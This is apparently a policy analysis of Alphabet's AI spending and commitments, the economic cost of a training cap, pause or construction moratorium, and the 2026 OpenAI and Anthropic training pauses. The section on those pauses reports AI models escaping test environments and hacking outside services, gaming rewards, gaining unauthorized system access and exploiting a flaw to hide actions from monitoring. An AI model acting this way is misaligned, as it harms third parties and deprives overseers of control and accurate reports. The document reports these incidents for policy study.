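In 2024 Alphabet could pay for its data centers from its advertising profits, but in 2026 it needed outside money.

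The usual measure is free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $84.9 billion and it spent $80.6 billion on capex, according to its filing for the June quarter (Alphabet, 2026). That left $4.3 billion, all of it from the first quarter. Free cash flow in the second quarter was negative $5.9 billion, the first negative figure in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

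Alphabet's free cash flow fell to negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capex of $51.4 billion was 121 percent of operating cash flow. The underlying business was slightly stronger than this result suggests, because Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and bought components for chips it sells to customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Without the fine, free cash flow would have been negative $3.9 billion.

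Alphabet is not close to running out of money. It had $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, including $75.2 billion of SpaceX shares that it cannot sell right away. But it raised much of that money from investors, issuing about $80 billion in bonds and $62 billion in common and preferred stock in nine months. The total was slightly more than its capex of $132 billion, though some of the proceeds went to other purposes, such as acquisitions and taxes on employees' shares.

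The dollar bonds that Alphabet issued in 2026 have an average maturity of 15 years, and some of its sterling bonds run until 2126, but its servers and network equipment generally last six years. Bondholders therefore depend on Alphabet earning money from several future generations of chips, or from its other businesses.

Analysts expect Alphabet to have negative free cash flow until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). A restriction on training could therefore hurt the company before it took effect, because investors who thought Congress was likely to pass a cap could immediately demand higher interest rates.

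### Over a trillion dollars in commitments

Capex only includes money a company has spent. Alphabet has also promised to buy much more equipment, energy and building space in the future.

Alphabet's purchase commitments and similar obligations came to $811 billion at the end of June, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* (2026). Of this, $200.7 billion was short-term. Contracts with more than a year to run included $707 billion in fixed or guaranteed payments, mostly for long-term supplies of components that Alphabet expects to receive by 2030. Leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers, added another $85.2 billion.

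By the end of September 2026, Alphabet's purchase commitments had grown to $924 billion, and its other obligations, including leases not yet begun, had grown to $152 billion. The total of $1.08 trillion includes payments due after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). At the rate of the first nine months of 2026, it would take more than six years of operating cash flow to cover that total.

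Alphabet also has $98.5 billion in commitments that it would have to pay only under certain conditions. According to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*, they include guarantees of other companies' data center leases and a possible obligation to buy back $6.6 billion of AI chip systems from customers. If a tenant defaulted on a guaranteed lease, Alphabet could use the building or rent it to someone else.

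The table sorts Alphabet's money by how firmly it is committed:

| Category | Amount | What Alphabet could still recover or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Capex from 2024 to September 2026 | $276 billion | The resale value of chips, land and buildings |
| Purchase commitments | $924 billion | Whatever suppliers agree to cancel or other buyers take over |
| Leases not yet begun and other obligations | $152 billion | Rent from subletting |
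| Contingent commitments | $98.5 billion | Everything, unless the conditions occur |
| Planned capex for the fourth quarter of 2026 | $63–73 billion | Whatever is not already under contract |
| Estimated capex for 2027 | $255 billion | Whatever is not already under contract |

The rows overlap because Alphabet has presumably already ordered much of the equipment it plans to install in 2027. Its short-term commitments in June were about as large as its capex forecast for all of 2026. If a halt began now, Alphabet could therefore drop little of its planned spending without breaking a contract.

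Only part of the first row is a sunk cost, since Alphabet could sell used chips or offices. But some of the commitments are almost sunk costs. Alphabet's energy contracts run as late as 2054 and generally have take-or-pay terms, so it must pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it uses less.

The trillion dollars also overstates what Alphabet could lose. It includes some content licenses and chips for sale to others, and customers had contracted for $560.8 billion of future Google Cloud services by the end of September. Not all of those customers are independent, however. About a third of that quarter's increase in contracted services came from Crux AI, a venture in which Alphabet owns a minority stake.

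### What each measure would strand

An asset is stranded when it can no longer earn the income its owner expected. A simple example gives a sense of the scale. Take Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and suppose 65 percent of that pays for servers and network equipment with a life of six years, as in Alphabet's recent spending, and the rest for buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Then a year of standing idle would waste:

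$24.7 billion ÷ 6 + $13.3 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $4.8 billion

With the four-year chip life that Wachter and Wachter assume, the loss is $6.8 billion. The Carnegie paper's estimate for a one-year delay, $5.5 billion per gigawatt, falls between the two figures.

**A training cap** would strand much less than this, because the chips could still serve paying customers. Even if an eighth of a one-gigawatt site stood idle, which is more than OpenAI's final training runs seem to use, the yearly loss would be under $1 billion. Owners would probably find other uses for the idle chips. Alphabet, for example, is so short of capacity that it rents some from other cloud companies.

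The larger cost of a cap is that future models might bring in less revenue. Companies ordered chips for 2028 and later because they expect demand to keep growing, and much of that growth may depend on better models. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow training runs about ten times larger than a recent frontier run, so it might hardly affect revenue for several years. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to recoup their investment from existing models while competitors offered similar ones at lower prices.

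Some costs would still decline if training were capped. Meta says its Muse model needs a lot of compute to run but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Better software could provide some of that improvement without any large training run.

**A training pause** has the same effect for as long as it lasts. A pause of a few months would mostly delay developers, since they could use the chips to serve customers and resume training later. Alphabet disclosed in the September filing that its AI agents had sometimes acted outside their intended scope during tests, which gives it a reason of its own to consider a pause.

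A pause would be far more expensive if inspectors had to shut sites down because they couldn't tell training from inference. Switching off all 15.7 gigawatts of IT capacity that Epoch AI tracks would waste between $75 billion and $107 billion per year, not counting lost profits. Better methods for verifying workloads could save owners a lot of money, which gives them a reason to help develop them.

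**A construction moratorium** would do the most damage to Alphabet's commitments. The company would have to take delivery of equipment with fewer places to install it, and might have to pay for energy it could not use. It could put some new chips in old buildings, if the rules allowed upgrades, or send them abroad, but the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill might prohibit both. Landlords and their lenders would share the losses if Alphabet's leases on unfinished buildings never began.

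Whether the higher value of existing data centers made up for this would depend on how much capacity an owner had running compared with how much it had ordered. Alphabet's commitments are almost four times as large as its capex since the start of 2024. If the moratorium wiped out a quarter of the value of those commitments, Alphabet's existing sites would have to gain about $270 billion in value to make up for it. Before the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's purchase commitments were only about $311 billion, so it had much less to lose.

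| Measure | Sites already running | Equipment and space under contract | Planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Keep serving customers | Remain useful, but may earn less | Likely to shrink if the cap is low |
| Training pause | Keep serving customers unless inspectors require a shutdown | Little effect if the pause is short | Delayed if the pause is long |
| Construction moratorium | Gain value | Large losses | Canceled or moved abroad |

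### How much of the economy depends on it

Few politicians would vote to halt AI investment if doing so would cause a recession. Estimates of that risk vary widely because economists measure different things.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. The asset manager PIMCO estimates that AI added only about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the same period.

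Part of the difference is that Furman's category includes computers and software unrelated to AI. He also counted the investment without subtracting imports. When an American company buys a $100 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. Statisticians subtract imports from GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output. PIMCO noted that US imports of servers and chips had risen by $180 billion since 2023, and spending on data center buildings by only about $16 billion.

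A share of growth can also look large when total growth is low. Furman cautioned that the rest of the economy would probably have grown faster without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

PIMCO's figure is the better guide to what a halt would cost. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics later produced a similar estimate, cited by Wachter and Wachter, that AI accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points.

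The exposure has grown since then. If a moratorium halved the $1,090 billion of spending estimated for 2027, the lost spending would equal 1.7 percent of US GDP. If two-thirds of it would have gone to imports or foreign sites, US output would fall by about 0.6 percent. That could turn a weak year into a recession, but it is much less than Furman's 92 percent seems to imply. A training cap that allowed construction to continue would have a smaller immediate effect.

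Falling share prices could add to the damage. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its third-quarter results, erasing $500 billion in market value, nearly ten times its capex for the quarter. AI spending was only one cause, as investors were also worried about slowing growth in its search business. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent. Its free cash flow over the previous 12 months had dropped to negative $42.4 billion.

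Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent after it reported strong cloud growth and lower capital spending than analysts had predicted. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors do not always punish a company for spending less.

### The profits that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter start by observing that the five hyperscalers risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow as fast as their investment. They ask how much more productive the AI sector must become for the investment to break even, but do not estimate how likely bankruptcy is.

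They assume that the companies' capital loses a quarter of its value each year. In 2022 the companies invested $155 billion, which they treat as just enough to replace what wore out, so their capital stock was $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will invest about $2,452 billion. Some of this expands the stock and some replaces worn-out equipment. In the model, the ideal stock grows in proportion to productivity, which gives:

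required productivity increase = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies are therefore investing as if AI had made their sector about 2.7 times as productive. If the real increase is smaller, the investment loses money. In the worst case, companies could miss interest payments and perhaps go bankrupt.

For individual companies, the same calculation gives results from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, with Alphabet at 3.1. Oracle's expansion looks especially ambitious because the company started with very little capital. But each figure rests on the assumption that the company acts as if it will be the sole survivor, so the figures are better for comparing companies than for predicting which will fail.

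The working paper has not gone through peer review, and its 2027 spending figures are estimates. It infers productivity from what companies spend, so it cannot show whether their managers are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble.

PIMCO roughly estimates that $200 billion of servers could support 4.9 billion monthly users. At $20 per user per month, the industry would earn about $1.2 trillion per year. PIMCO doubts that labor savings alone could justify such sums and thinks AI will also have to produce valuable new ideas and products. If that requires much more capable models, a strict training cap would remove a large part of the expected return even if every data center stayed open.

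### Election spending

The industry has also spent money to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favors a single national AI policy over separate state laws. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

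These sums are large for American elections but tiny for the companies. The first two combined equal what the four largest companies together spent on capex about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

The money did not prevent the industry's losses in November, when voters backed nearly all the local restrictions on data centers. It may have more influence on training rules, which fewer voters follow closely. Campaign donations can also discourage politicians from proposing bills, and election results would not show that.

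### Does the investment rule out a pause?

One can easily argue from these numbers that a pause has become implausible. Five companies are spending the equivalent of more than 2 percent of US GDP. They have committed to decades of payments to suppliers and landlords, and they now need to sell bonds as well as use their profits to keep building. Shareholders, chip makers, utilities and construction workers would lose income from a sudden stop. A politician would have to impose these visible losses now to reduce a danger that many voters consider remote.

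A government deciding whether to cap or pause AI training should ignore sunk costs. These include whatever Alphabet cannot recover of the $276 billion it has spent since 2024, and any future payments it cannot get out of. This principle is less useful for predicting the government's decision, because owners will fight to protect their future income.

Sunk investment also makes owners reluctant to close data centers voluntarily. Once a data center is finished, its owner is better off running it than closing it as long as revenue covers electricity, staff and maintenance. Existing sites could therefore stay open for years even if revenue is disappointing.

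Another reply is that fixed assets give governments bargaining power. A company can threaten to go elsewhere before it builds, but afterwards it has to deal with the government where its buildings are. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in the 1970s, when governments were demanding better terms from foreign mining and oil companies. A government could use the same leverage to require inspections or reports on large training runs, since a company would rather accept them than abandon a $38 billion site.

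That leverage has limits. Buildings, substations and power contracts cannot be moved, but owners can ship chips, which make up most of the cost, to another country unless export rules prevent it. Equipment ordered but not yet received is even easier to redirect. A government that used this leverage too aggressively would also discourage future projects, though people who want a construction moratorium might not object to that.

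The companies themselves might benefit from an agreed slowdown, though none wants to slow down alone. Wachter and Wachter point to research on technology races, in which each competitor invests as if it will win a disproportionate share of the market, so together they build more than is good for them.

Judging by its figures, a slowdown could help Alphabet cover its capex from operating cash flow. If it kept capex at the third-quarter level, cash flow would have to grow by only 8 percent to cover it, leaving the fine aside, compared with 34 percent to cover the $255 billion estimated for 2027. Under Wachter and Wachter's formula, the productivity increase the five companies need would fall from 2.7-fold to about 2-fold if they spent as forecast through 2026 and then only replaced old equipment.

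Such an agreement would be difficult to arrange. Competitors that agree to limit their output can violate antitrust law, so the government would probably have to take part. Alphabet's supply contracts would also prevent a deep cut in spending. Slower spending would not necessarily slow training, because a company could build less while devoting more of its existing chips to a single large run.

The buildout could also end without any policy. If customers were unwilling to pay enough for AI, investors would stop lending and companies would cancel what they could. Wachter and Wachter compare this scenario to the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, where demand came too late to rescue many investors.

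A market crash would work like a construction moratorium in some ways, but it would lower the value of existing data centers instead of raising it. Bankrupt owners would sell chips cheaply, and the surviving developers could afford larger training runs. A crash might weaken the industry's opposition to a training cap, but it might also make governments afraid to impose further losses on the industry.

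## The OpenAI and Anthropic training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026 without a government order. Both companies depend on large amounts of rented compute, so their pauses are the most direct evidence of whether a developer that has committed to renting so much compute can stop training. The completed pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and much of the company's work continued during each one.

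Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL). A model that practices tasks with a web browser or a command line can do damage during training, before any customer has used it.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let workloads resume one at a time.

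The company also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It announced this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the two weeks had ended. Besides the attack, it cited early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued. In a newsletter, OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

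The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on September 1. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at Stargate. The summer's pauses delayed a very large project but did not stop it.

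A second, broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), and decided not to resume training the model involved.

This pause ended on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, so the pause began around September 20. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to September 25, but that was probably when OpenAI announced a pause already under way.

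Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

In late September OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorized scope or telling users clearly what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the base model and train it further with RL, so the cancellation did not stop training, and OpenAI hasn't written off the compute it used for the model.

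### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had intervened in its training before the summer. In February it discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments (the simulated tasks in which models practice) for about a month. It found problems in over 10 percent of the environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this as a freeze on changing the tasks, not on training.

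On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. It then paused the higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. The company said it had used the pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments that contain its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

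In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may already have been pausing some of those models' training.

Anthropic's latest and longest pause was announced on November 30 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who postponed pretraining of the company's next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety, compliance and monitoring, and more than 100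 other employees are following them.

| Company and time | What stopped | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research and customer services |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Largest planned RL run | Start date not public | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Other RL |
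| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Apparently customer services |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

### Investment during the pauses

Neither company mentioned cutting orders for chips or data centers in its posts. In the same newsletter that explained its August pause, OpenAI announced that it was joining the 8-gigawatt project in Pike County, Ohio. By Epoch AI's estimates, computing capacity at Abilene doubled between late May and the beginning of November, a period that includes all of OpenAI's pauses.

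The four largest hyperscalers also barely changed their combined spending forecast for 2026 between July and October. Microsoft cut its own forecast slightly and blamed late deliveries. No hyperscaler is known to have changed its spending because of a training pause.

Both developers were also preparing to sell shares to the public. In September, Nolan (2026) wrote that they had paused some training while reportedly working towards trillion-dollar listings. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history.

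The sale shows that investors would finance a developer that had recently paused some of its training. It is weaker evidence of how they viewed the six-week delay, because Amodei announced that 11 days after the sale. The shares fell below their initial price of $83 in the week before his announcement, so that fall wasn't a reaction to it.

The pauses were thus compatible with heavy investment, but they were too short to be a strong test of whether longer pauses would be. Companies order chips and buildings years ahead, so a two-week halt gives them little reason to change those orders. A pause can even serve investors' interests. If a company is about to sell shares, another hacking incident might cost it more than a short delay would.

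Better safeguards also increase the demand for compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that inference would have to shrink by about a sixth to make room. A developer that pauses to install such monitoring may therefore want more data centers afterwards.

There is some evidence that investment limits how far a company will slow down. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says the company may lengthen the wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly, though this is the outlet's interpretation.

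Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, citing rivals who might not stop. Six months later, it paused some training anyway. A company can evidently be willing to pause training while refusing to commit to it in advance.

### From weeks to years

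Leaving a gigawatt of chips and buildings idle wastes about $13 to $19 million per day, by the estimates used for Alphabet. An eleven-day pause would waste roughly $145 to $205 million, or about half a percent of the site's capital cost, while a three-year pause would waste $14 to $20 billion, or around 40 to 50 percent of it.

These figures assume that everything stands idle, which did not happen in 2026. For example, six weeks of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would cost about $1.7 billion at the full rate, but the company can still use those chips to serve customers.

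A growing supply of chips also makes a short delay easier to recover from. Suppose Anthropic's compute triples each year, as the world's total did in 2025. After a six-week delay, it would have about 13 percent more chips, and a run that would have taken 100 days would take about 88. Anthropic would make up about 12 of the 42 days it lost.

The same growth would cause problems in a long pause. If owners tripled their compute every year for three years, they would end up with 27 times as much, and the first new training run could be far larger than any before it. Governments could prevent this with a training cap or a limit on construction. But owners who expected a three-year pause would be unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate, so a long pause would probably reduce investment, which the pauses of 2026 did not.

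Competition would also matter more in a longer pause. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could skip one release, but a company that stopped for years while its competitors continued might lose most of its customers. Neither company has tried a pause that long, and no law required either of them to stay paused once it wanted to restart.

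### Who could confirm a pause

Outsiders learned about most of these pauses late. OpenAI disclosed its October 1 restart on October 23, and Anthropic revealed its summer pause after most of the training had resumed. Such delays matter little when a company pauses for its own reasons, but they would matter a great deal if one company had agreed to stop only as long as another did. In the 22 days between OpenAI's restart and its disclosure, the site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents used as an example for MIRI's treaty could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

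METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, reviewed some of OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review was about security, so it did not establish whether training had stopped.

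In their calls for a coordinated slowdown, the companies recognize the need for verification but leave open much of how it would work. In July, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. In its August post, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible, but it did not explain how anyone would verify compliance or propose a limit on FLOP or data centers.

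Amodei called for a slower pace in a September essay and proposed a federal law in November. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, and government agencies or licensed organizations would test their models. Independent evaluators would also work inside the companies with the same access as employees. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

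Evaluators inside a company could find out whether chips were training a model or serving customers, which satellites and power meters cannot show. They could also check whether a new model was helping to build its successor. But they could only inspect companies that let them in, so governments would still need chip records and satellite images to find a developer training a model in secret.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei's November essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Unlike a fixed FLOP cap, such a limit would not loosen as algorithms improved. However, inspectors can count chips before a run starts, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. OpenAI also wants California's AI safety law, SB 53, to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious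 incidents during training and evaluation. This monitoring could detect another escape but would not limit the size of a run.

A slowdown that binds every American developer would require federal action. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. But Trump told reporters soon afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and he intended to keep it there, as Condon reports. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. If federal policy stays the same, it will have to decide whether to pause without knowing whether its rivals will stop too.
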